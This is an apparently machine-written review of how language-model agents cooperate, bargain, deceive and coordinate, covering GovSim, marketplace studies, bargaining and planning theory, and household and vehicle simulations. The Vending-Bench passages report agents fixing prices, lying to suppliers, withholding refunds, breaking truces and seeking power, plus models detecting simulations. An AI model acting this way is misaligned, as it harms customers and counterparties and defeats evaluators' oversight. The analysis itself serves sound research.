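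In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) made one of four agents in GovSim uncooperative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a plan for this agent to follow one of six strategies, such as greed, deception or threats, and revised the plan after every round. In the table, the results with an uncooperative agent are averages over all six strategies.

| Model | All cooperative: runs that lasted | All cooperative: average rounds | One uncooperative: runs that lasted | One uncooperative: average rounds |
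|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 12.0 | 20% | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 12.0 | 0% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 10.0 | 0% | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 6.7 | 20% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 8.0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 |

When all the agents were cooperative, only the two GPT models' groups were perfectly stable. When one agent was uncooperative, some groups still lasted all 12 rounds. The researchers therefore overstate both results when they summarise them as perfect stability among cooperative agents and collapse within one to seven rounds when one agent is uncooperative. Mistral 7B's groups collapsed immediately with or without an uncooperative agent, so that agent doesn't explain their failure.

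One greedy plan was to take 25 units every round. If the other three agents keep taking 10 each, as agents did on average in the stable groups, the group takes 55 a round, and the pool starts successive rounds with 100, 90, 70 and 30 units. In the fourth round, the agents ask for more than is left and the pool collapses. The greedy agent has received at most 100 units, less than the 120 it would have had after 12 rounds of taking 10.

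The other three could save the pool by cutting their own share to 8. The group would then take 49 units a round, and the pool would refill each time. Over 12 rounds, each of the three would get 96 units, more than twice what they get if the pool collapses, but the greedy agent would get 300. The group's survival therefore depends on how the other agents respond as well as on the greedy one, and the response that saves the pool also rewards the greedy agent.

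The experiment shows how vulnerable these groups are, but not how often an agent would become greedy on its own, because the greedy agent was instructed to deplete the resource as fast as possible. In the published version of the study, Kulshreshtha and colleagues also used language models to look for uncooperative agents. The models detected some of the behaviours but largely missed others.

Agents that can make their own rules may still not adopt the ones they need. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a version of GovSim in which five agents write rules as short programs and vote on them. The rules can penalise large catches, transfer resources or remove a member. When the fishery could no longer support all five, agents readily proposed rules that would remove members to save the rest, but almost never passed them.

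## How agents bargain and play when information is hidden

Agents that share a queue or a budget do best when they disclose what their users need, but an agent negotiating a price has a reason to withhold that information, because the other side can use it to get a better deal.

### A bargain over 20

Suppose a seller will accept 40 or more for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to 60. Each is represented by an agent that knows only its own user's limit. At a price p, the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 60 − p, so any deal between the two limits creates a total gain of 20, and the price determines how they share it.

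If a seller would accept as little as 40 and a buyer would pay as much as 60, a deal creates a gain of 20. If the seller's agent reveals its limit, the buyer's agent can offer 40 and refuse to go higher, and the buyer gets the whole gain if the seller's agent accepts. If the buyer's agent reveals its limit instead, the seller's agent can hold out for 60.

The agents could agree to state their limits and meet in the middle, at 50. But a seller's agent that claimed a limit of 56 would get 58. If the buyer's agent also exaggerated and claimed 44, the stated limits would not overlap, and they would lose a deal that suited both.

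Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no set of bargaining rules can fully solve this problem when participation is voluntary, nobody subsidises the trade and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile. For example, if each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, then even under the best possible rules, self-interested traders make a deal only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25. They achieve 84% of the possible gains but miss deals with smaller gaps, including the bicycle sale, where the gap is 20.

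A better bargainer can therefore help its user either by getting a better price, which only transfers money from the other side, or by completing deals that a worse bargainer would have lost.

### Trading for colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured both effects with real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent and a $100 budget. The agents posted listings and haggled in a Slack channel without consulting anyone.

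Anthropic ran four copies of this market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants carried out the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, but they learned which one only after answering a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

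The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

These price effects are substantial compared with the median sale price of $12 and the average of about $20. If the effects are additive, an item would cost about $5 more when Opus sold to Haiku than when Haiku sold to Opus. The extra deals don't necessarily mean Opus created more value overall, because its users may have bought things that Haiku users would otherwise have bought. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes they may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

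The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when the seller's agent was Opus and $38 when it was Haiku. In the all-Opus conversation, which Anthropic published, the buyer's agent said it could spend up to $100, but the seller's agent asked for only $75 and came down to $65. Everyone had the same $100 budget, so the buyer's agent revealed little, but the exchange suggests that these agents didn't use every advantage they had.

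Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, which explained almost all of the difference. Buyers who asked for them didn't pay less. Anthropic cites two studies from 2025. Zhu, Sun and colleagues also found an advantage for larger models, but Imas, Lee and Misra found that users' prompts did affect the results.

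### Whether users noticed

Participants rated deals by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 1 means unfair to one party and 7 means unfair to the other. An average near 4 could also come from unfair deals in both directions that cancel out. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result.

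Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because at least 20 of the 28 participants would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be significant. But an ordinary user, who sees only one outcome instead of the four these participants could compare, would be even less likely to notice that another model could have sold the bicycle for $27 more.

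The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and one asked for an agent that wouldn't seem like "a haggler". Businesses that compete for customers have more reason to exploit a weak agent.

### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market from Microsoft in which assistant agents represent consumers and service agents represent competing businesses. The strongest models came close to the greatest possible total benefit, but only under ideal search conditions, and results worsened sharply as the market grew.

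All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying faster gave an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. Suppose three restaurants make offers worth 5, 10 and 15 to a customer. An assistant that reads all three can get 15. One that accepts the first gets 10 on average if the order is random, and 5 if the worst restaurant always replies first. Restaurants facing such an assistant have more reason to reply faster than to improve their offers.

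This loss can occur even if no one discovers the customer's limit, because the assistant stops before learning what else is available. The agents that had to choose between two peers similarly settled on one too early. According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Magentic Marketplace Is Shaping the Future of Agentic Digital Markets*, only a few models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, consistently resisted every method of manipulation in the tests.

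### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, created a harsher market in Vending-Bench 2, where an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of which are adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The web page *Andon Labs* quotes one Arena test's instructions, which threatened underperforming agents with shutdown.

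In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. It recruited all three competitors, according to Claude World. Opus 4.6 also told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you" while buying from others, and got a 40% discount. At the end of the year, it listed not paying refunds among its successful strategies. Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview also behaved deceptively and sought power.

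Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, still fixed prices, though less than earlier models, and it reports none of their other misconduct. In one run, the model considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deceptive negotiation had returned with Claude Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote. The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the models were equally likely to collude.

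Other companies' models also deceive rivals. In a July round between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Such agreements aren't binding, as in the repeated pricing games, but falsely promising to keep one can make rivals easier to undercut.

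TechFeed reports that Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The agents knew that their rivals were AIs, but not which model ran each machine, because the models used human pseudonyms. We can't conclude from one round that Sol is a better trader than Opus 5, since the difference is small and a few early deals may have decided it.

### The training behind the lies

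Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 partly explains the lies. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. It found that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 was easier to cheat than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a supplier's "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Anthropic likewise attributes Opus 4.8's worse business results to scams and weak negotiation, and is working on training to restore business ability without the misconduct.

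Some of the decline may instead have come from Opus 4.8's reasoning setting. At the maximum setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to summarise and clear its context more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the extra summaries made it forget more. Opus 4.8 did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

Price-fixing remained after Anthropic removed the business training, contrary to Anderson's claim that the misconduct disappeared. The models with and without this training probably differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't show how much of the change came from the training. A controlled test would train two copies of one model identically except for the business training.

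Anderson also warns against relying on another model to penalise dishonesty during training. He argues that if lying still earns a high reward, agents will be under pressure to lie more subtly. Rewarding honest profits would require detecting which profits came from lies, which is hard when a supplier can't check a claim about a rival's quote.

### Bluffing in poker

Games make an agent's claims easier to check because the researcher knows what each player holds. They also let the researcher measure two skills separately, working out what others are hiding and making others believe something false, whereas a bank balance reflects both together.

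A single poker bet shows how the two depend on each other. Suppose the pot holds 100, and player 1 has a winning hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise. Player 2 can beat only the worthless hand. Player 1 may bet another 100, and if player 1 does, player 2 must match the bet or fold.

If player 1 bets only with winning hands, player 2 should always fold, so player 1 wins the 100 in the pot half the time and averages 50. The honest bet reveals the hand, as the honest seller revealed the limit. Now let a share b of player 1's bets be bluffs. Player 2 wins 200 by matching a bluff and loses 100 by matching a real bet, so matching and folding are equally good when

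200b = 100(1 − b), which gives b = 1/3.

Player 1 reaches this share by betting with every winning hand and half the worthless ones. Player 2 should match half the bets, so that a bluff is as likely to win 100 as to lose 100. Player 1 then averages 75, so being able to bluff is worth 25 per round, but only because player 2 responds sensibly. Against someone who matches every bet, player 1 should never bluff and would average 100.

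A high poker score may come from bluffing well, reading opponents well, or calculating probabilities alone. *Game-Theoretic Lens*, a survey by Hao and colleagues, cites two tests of how models play games. GTBench covers ten classic games, including card games, negotiation and auctions. In the other test, GameBench, GPT-4 struggled to match people. Both tests date from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to how well current models play.

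The survey also describes newer work that trains models by having them play against themselves. In SPIRAL, two agents play competitive language games over many turns, which also improves their general problem-solving. MARSHAL uses both cooperative and competitive games, with reported gains on other multi-agent tests. These results suggest that competition teaches agents some ordinary reasoning, which they can use without deceiving anyone.

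### Hidden roles in Werewolf

In social deduction games, some players need to infer hidden roles and others need to hide theirs. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know one another, while the villagers know only their own role and have to infer the others. The werewolves remove a villager each night, and by day everyone discusses who the werewolves are and votes to remove a suspect.

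Win rates in Werewolf don't separate skill at deception from skill at inference. A werewolf may win because it lies well or because the villagers reason badly, and if a stronger model plays both sides, it may do both better without changing the win rate. Researchers could test inference by keeping the werewolves fixed and comparing different models as villagers. In a game with seven players and two werewolves, a villager who accuses another player at random is right a third of the time, so a useful villager has to do better. Researchers could test deception by keeping the villagers fixed and measuring how much a werewolf's messages lower the villagers' private estimates of the probability that it is a werewolf.

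Real bargaining depends much more on inference than on lying. A buyer's agent can decline to state its limit, compare suppliers and ask for proof of a rival's quote without making a false statement. But an honest agent still needs to recognise deception, as Opus 4.8's losses to scammers show. Some Claude models did recognise it when one of their own scouts lied.

### From games to markets

Poker players accept bluffing as part of the game, but a customer who is owed a refund has not agreed to be misled, so an agent that bluffs at cards may still deal honestly with customers. For the same reason, honest conduct in ordinary tests doesn't guarantee honest conduct under competition. Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models days before the reports about the model's Arena run, according to TechFeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending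 Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds in the vending tests, but cautions that a simulation doesn't prove it would do so in a live business.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a simulation. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in one, and sometimes reasoned about how the simulation might punish it. When it declined to do something unethical, it seemed to fear the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited honesty and integrity. An agent that is motivated by fear of punishment might behave worse in a real market with weak enforcement, or better in one where fraud leads to a lawsuit.

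In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Opus 4.8 distinguished real sessions from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. When Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, its behaviour changed only modestly. This is some evidence that the model behaves similarly in tests and in real use, but the experiment didn't involve rival businesses.

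## From single-agent theory to several agents in a physical space

A poker player has to predict an opponent who is also predicting them. Single-agent theory leaves out this problem. It assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, that a belief about the current state captures everything useful in the agent's past, and that the agent is separate from the world it models. Each assumption can fail when other agents act and learn in the same environment.

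### What a belief about the world leaves out

*Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2014) describes a small test problem, the decentralised tiger. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and treasure behind the other, with equal probability. At each step, an agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. When both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The agents can't talk, and they earn the most by opening the treasure door together.

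Suppose agent 1 hears the tiger on the left and then on the right. It again believes that the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, as it did at the start. A single agent could safely forget both sounds. But agent 2 has also listened twice, and there is a 74.5% chance (0.85² + 0.15²) that it heard the tiger on the same side both times. Agent 2 may therefore be about to open a door, which it had no reason to do at the start. Agent 1's best action may therefore differ from its best action at the start, even though its belief about the tiger is the same.

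### Counting joint plans

A plan specifies an action for every sequence of observations an agent might receive. In the tiger problem, there is one such sequence at the first step (the empty one), two at the second and four at the third. A three-step plan therefore contains seven choices among three actions, so one agent has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible plans. Two agents have 2,187², or about 4.8 million, joint plans.

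In general, n agents with |A| actions and |O| observations each have

|A|ⁿᵐ joint plans, where m = 1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|ʰ⁻¹

and h is the number of steps. The table gives the numbers for three actions and two observations.

| Steps | Plans for one agent | Joint plans for two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | about 206 trillion |
| 5 | about 618 trillion | about 3.8 × 10²⁹ |

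The number of plans is only part of the difficulty. A central controller that received both agents' observations and chose both actions would have even more plans, about 10²⁰ for three steps. But it could work backwards from the last step and find the best pair of actions for each belief separately. Two separate agents can't split up the problem this way, because whether agent 1 should open the left door depends on what agent 2 would do after each sound it might have heard, and agent 2's choices depend in turn on agent 1's plan.

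### The worst case and the usual case

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, show how much harder it is to plan over a limited number of steps when control is split among agents with separate views. The result dates from the early 2000s. One agent that sees the full state can find a best plan in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For one agent with a partial view, the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. For two or more agents with separate views and a shared reward, the problem is NEXP-complete.

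NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so no polynomial-time method can solve every Dec-POMDP. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a problem of size n.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle with a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares and a set of tiles with rules about which may lie side by side. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit, over 40 steps. Each agent then names a tile for its own square. The pair loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, or if both agents got the same square and named different tiles. Since any two squares may come up, the agents can be sure to avoid the penalty only if their plans contain a valid tiling of the whole grid, which has over a million entries.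 A single agent that saw both squares would only need to find two tiles that fit together.

Some problems are easier because the agents affect each other less. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers agents that each observe and act on only their own part of the world, such as two robots that clean separate floors. If their combined observations reveal the full state, the problem is NP-complete, which is still hard, but much easier than the general problem.

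Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, reduce the computation needed as interchangeable agents are added. Over two steps, an agent with two possible actions and two possible observations has eight plans, so twelve such agents have about 69 billion joint plans. If only the number of agents following each plan matters, there are 50,388 cases. For a fixed number of steps and a few groups of interchangeable agents, the number of cases grows polynomially with the number of agents. But the method requires that swapping two agents' actions or observations never changes the outcome. Two copies of one language model don't meet this condition if only one can edit a particular file.

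Oliehoek and colleagues note that guaranteeing a plan within a fixed distance of the best is also NEXP-complete, so settling for a nearly best plan doesn't avoid the worst-case difficulty. Methods without this guarantee can still work well on particular problems. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) found plans for a box-pushing task of up to 100 steps that scored within 1% of an upper bound on the best possible score.

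Koops and colleagues' planner keeps only the last few observations. With two possible observations at each step, an agent can have 2⁹⁹ different histories after 99 steps, but only eight different records of the last three. They also calculate an upper bound, which is how well the agents could do if they were regularly told the state, since this extra information can only help. The plans perform close to this bound, which proves that they are nearly optimal, although the same method might do badly on another task.

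Language-model agents don't search through all joint plans either. The complexity result therefore limits what anyone can guarantee about their coordination, but it doesn't predict how often they will fail at a given task.

### Partners that learn

So far the rules of the world have stayed fixed. If a partner's policy also stays fixed, an agent can treat the partner as part of its environment, and single-agent theory still applies. The theory no longer applies in this way when the partner learns, because the partner's policy then changes.

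Suppose two robots meet in a narrow corridor and can pass only if both keep to their own left or both to their own right. Robot 1 keeps left and robot 2 keeps right, so they block each other. Each then switches sides, which would have worked if the other had not also switched, so they block each other again. If both continue to learn this way, they never pass.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, argue that much of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, is weak because it improves a policy using past data, although the other agents may have changed since that data was collected. A language model's weights usually stay fixed during a task, but its behaviour can still change as its context grows.

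An agent could instead try to predict how its partner will change. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a weight, and raises the weights of those that predict well. A hypothesis can describe a partner that learns, so the method does not require the partner's future behavior to resemble its past behavior.

### The grain of truth problem

The method works if the true hypothesis is in the set and starts with some positive weight w, however small. Game theorists call this a *grain of truth*. Let μ(x) be the probability that the true hypothesis gives to a sequence of events x, and let ξ(x) be the weighted average over all the hypotheses. The average includes the true hypothesis with weight w, so ξ(x) ≥ wμ(x), and therefore

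log₂(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w).

If w is one in a thousand, the agent's total prediction loss is at most about 10 bits higher than that of an agent that knew the truth from the beginning. This limit holds however long the sequence is, so the agent's predictions must eventually become accurate.

Without a grain of truth, an agent may never learn even a simple pattern. Suppose it gives equal initial weight to two hypotheses: that its partner keeps left 70% of the time, or 30% of the time. The partner actually alternates, starting with left. After every even number of rounds, the evidence balances and the agent predicts left with probability 50%. After every odd number, it predicts left with probability 58%, and the partner goes right. More data never helps, because neither hypothesis includes alternation.

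In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian agents in a repeated game approach an equilibrium if each has a grain of truth about the others. Meulemans and colleagues explain why this condition is hard to meet. Suppose agent 1 considers only partners that always keep to one side. Agent 2 isn't sure what agent 1 will do, so its best policy is to watch and adapt, which isn't among agent 1's hypotheses. If agent 1 adds this policy to its set, its own best policy may change to keeping left for a while to teach agent 2 a habit. Agent 2 must then consider partners that teach, which may change its own best policy again. Adding policies one at a time may never end, so the agents need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best policies of agents that use the same set.

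### AIXI and other agents

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, comes close to considering every hypothesis. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program can approximate in a certain way, and it gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. A description ten bits shorter gives a hypothesis 1,024 times the starting weight. AIXI then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

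No computer program can carry out these calculations exactly, so AIXI's own behaviour lies outside the class of programs it considers. Its hypotheses therefore don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. It has no grain of truth about such a world, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its predictions will become accurate, though they might still be good in some cases.

AIXI also treats itself as separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. AIXI never considers that something in the world could change how it makes decisions, but a real agent runs on hardware that others can reprogram or switch off.

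An obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter examine this variant, joint AIXI, in a world where each observation copies the agent's last action. They prove that some sequence of actions makes the probability the agent gives to its observations fall towards zero. But an adversary chooses the actions in this proof, and the agent might never choose them itself. A modified version does learn predictable worlds like this one.

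Researchers have solved the grain of truth problem in theory with a *reflective oracle*. This imaginary device answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to print 1, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, so the program prints 1 exactly half the time. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used such oracles to define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds with other agents of its kind.

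### Agents that include themselves in the world

Meulemans and colleagues extend this solution to agents that model themselves as part of the world. Each hypothesis describes a *universe*, including the agent's own actions, so the agent is uncertain about itself as well as about others. Meulemans and colleagues construct sets of hypotheses that contain universes with several such agents. They prove that the agents' predictions become accurate and that the agents approach a state in which each one's policy is the best available given its own beliefs.

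An agent in this theory can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. If an agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability p, it expects 3p from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting, so it should cooperate if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Under classical game theory, the agent should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the other's choice and defecting scores more whatever the other does.

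Copies of one language model often make the same choice, so Meulemans and colleagues suggest that this reasoning could help them coordinate with little communication. It could also harm outsiders such as customers, because copies acting as competing sellers would favour a high price if they expected each other to choose the same one.

The proofs assume exact Bayesian reasoning, unlimited computation and access to an oracle, so they don't show that language models will learn to predict one another. The proofs also don't guarantee good outcomes, because an agent may wrongly believe that any change of policy would be a disaster, never try one, and so never discover its mistake. Another theorem shows that agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to find the best policy even with a grain of truth, and every practical planner has some such limit.

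### Two planners in one home

Agents in a physical space also have to predict partners whose actions take time and who may be out of sight. PARTNR, a 2025 benchmark by Chang and colleagues, tests this in a simulator with household tasks such as moving plates to the kitchen. One language-model agent controls a robot, and another controls a simulated human. An action such as walking to a table takes many simulator steps, so an agent usually has to choose its next action while its partner is still carrying one out.

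Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, used 1,000 of these tasks to separate three kinds of information about a partner. In the original benchmark, the robot could also see what the human saw, so they first limited each agent to its own view. The agents knew the layout of the house but had to find the objects, and they couldn't send messages. The researchers then added up to three features:

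- *Observation*: when both agents are in the same room, each sees what the other is doing, such as "Picking apple_0", and what the other currently sees.
- *Shared knowledge*: when they are in the same room, software combines everything they know about where objects are, without recording who found what.
- *Prediction*: before choosing an action, each agent has to predict its partner's next one.

The table gives the success rate and the average number of simulator steps without prediction.

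| Model | Neither | Shared knowledge | Observation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9%, 4,214 | 54.3%, 4,914 | 58.8%, 4,022 | 62.3%, 3,781 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0%, 3,056 | 76.9%, 3,041 | 76.2%, 3,425 | 77.5%, 3,095 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4%, 4,118 | 79.9%, 3,081 | 81.2%, 3,193 | 81.1%, 2,911 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3%, 3,857 | 82.2%, 2,951 | 83.6%, 3,112 | 82.4%, 2,794 |

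Shared knowledge cut the number of steps by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek, with almost no change in success. It had no such benefit for the Llama models, and the smaller one took 17% more steps and succeeded less often.

Szlatincsán and colleagues conclude that observation mainly improves the quality of the work and shared knowledge mainly improves its speed. The difference is less clear in their results, because observation also cut the number of steps Gemini and DeepSeek took by about a fifth. It raised their success rates by only about one point, which could be chance, since each condition ran once. The clearest benefit of observation was a drop in unnecessary moves of objects, from 44% to 33% of actions for Gemini and from 38% to 28% for DeepSeek. With shared knowledge alone, the figures were 38% and 35%. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the value of watching a partner, because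 observation also gave each agent the partner's current view of the room.

The smaller Llama model may have done worse with shared knowledge because it couldn't tell why objects had moved. If a cup the agent left on a table is now in the kitchen, the agent needs to know whether its partner put it there on purpose. The coding agents that overwrote more of their partner's work after seeing its edit history may have had a similar problem. The researchers suggest labelling shared information with its source, but they haven't tested this.

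### Why prediction made the agents worse

Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. When neither of the other features was used, adding prediction reduced DeepSeek's success rate from 82.3% to 75.2% and made its tasks take 42% more steps. Agents with prediction mentioned their partners much more often in their reasoning, but they may have relied too heavily on their guesses. For example, an agent that wrongly expects its partner to fetch a plate may not fetch it itself.

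The predictions were often wrong. Even with both observation and shared knowledge, the best predictor, the larger Llama model, named the right type of action only about 56% of the time. That figure counts a prediction as correct if it matched either the partner's current action or its next one. For example, an agent that sees its partner walking can answer "navigate" and be marked correct without foreseeing that the partner will then put down a cup. When only the partner's next action counted, the highest accuracy was about 35%.

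This doesn't contradict the theorems about Bayesian agents, because those agents' predictions eventually become accurate. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. As its robot's accuracy rose from 28% to 49%, the loss from predicting fell from 7.1 to 2.4 points. The test may also put prediction at a disadvantage, because agents could write at most 250 tokens before each action, and a prediction left less room for other reasoning.

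Of the two agents, only the human could clean, fill or switch on objects, and it often had to wait until someone had moved them. The robot completed slightly more than half of the subtasks and usually finished first. Observation and shared knowledge saved time mainly by shortening the period when the human was still working alone. A household robot that tries to complete as many subtasks as possible could therefore leave a person with the slowest part of the job, although the "human" here was another language model and might not behave like a person.

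### Vehicles that negotiate

In a line of vehicles, one agent's movement directly limits the next agent's. In *MACRO-LLM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave each of eight simulated vehicles its own language-model agent. The vehicles had to keep safe, steady gaps while catching up or slowing down, and each could communicate only with those next to it.

Each agent proposes actions for itself and its neighbours, predicts what would follow over the next few steps, and sends the proposal to those neighbours. If the proposals conflict, the agents revise them for a limited number of rounds. After each action, an agent can adjust its strategy if the results have worsened.

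The agents send only averages and spreads of what they know. These summaries travel one vehicle further in each round, so after r rounds an agent has information from up to r + 1 vehicles away. But a single average can be misleading. If the vehicle ahead is moving at 10 metres per second and the one behind at 20, the average of 15 describes neither. Chen and colleagues therefore have agents summarise the two directions separately, and prove that, under their assumptions, this gives a tighter limit on the error.

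With GPT-4o, the variation in the gaps between vehicles as they caught up was 0.41, compared with 0.99 for the best alternative. The method was less good at matching speeds, where a trained reinforcement-learning system made smaller errors. In tests with up to 32 vehicles, all of them settled within 40 seconds. The method also did well overall at controlling a simulated pandemic, but the results depended on the model and the city. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the pandemic lasted 11 days in New York, compared with 52 for the best alternative, but 46 days in Helsinki, compared with 13.

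Prediction seems to help here, since removing the component that predicts future steps made the gaps between vehicles much less steady. Removing it also disabled the scores that agents use to judge proposals, so losing prediction may not explain the whole decline. Still, vehicles in a line are easier to predict than someone tidying a house, and these agents tell each other their plans, while the household agents had to guess.

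### From text to robots

These experiments support some findings from text-based groups. Agents that have the relevant facts can still coordinate badly, as many of the clinic agents did. When Szlatincsán and colleagues gave the two Llama models complete information about every object, tasks took 43% fewer steps, but about 94% of the smaller model's wasted work and 86% of the larger one's remained. The vehicle results also provide some evidence that a fixed procedure for exchanging proposals helps, since the gaps between vehicles became much less steady without negotiation.

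These two studies leave other findings untested. Software shared the household agents' knowledge automatically, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have told each other what they knew. Neither study compares its group with a single controller that has all the information, although earlier work with PARTNR found that central control can make the agents more efficient. The agents in both studies shared a goal, so the results don't show whether robots that serve competing users would collude, deceive one another or fight over a task.

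Both studies took place in simulation, and Chen and colleagues leave tests on physical hardware to future work. The household simulator identified every object correctly and carried out every action perfectly. A real robot may confuse two cups, drop one or misunderstand its partner's actions. The simulated agents also shared knowledge instantly and without errors, so the 25% saving may be optimistic for real robots. Language models are also slow, and Chen and colleagues intend theirs to set strategy while a faster controller handles the driving.

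Mistakes may also be harder to reverse in a physical space. The Claude agents that fought over a program could restore one another's access and delete their harmful code once they agreed to stop, but robots that fight over a task could break objects or injure someone before they stop.
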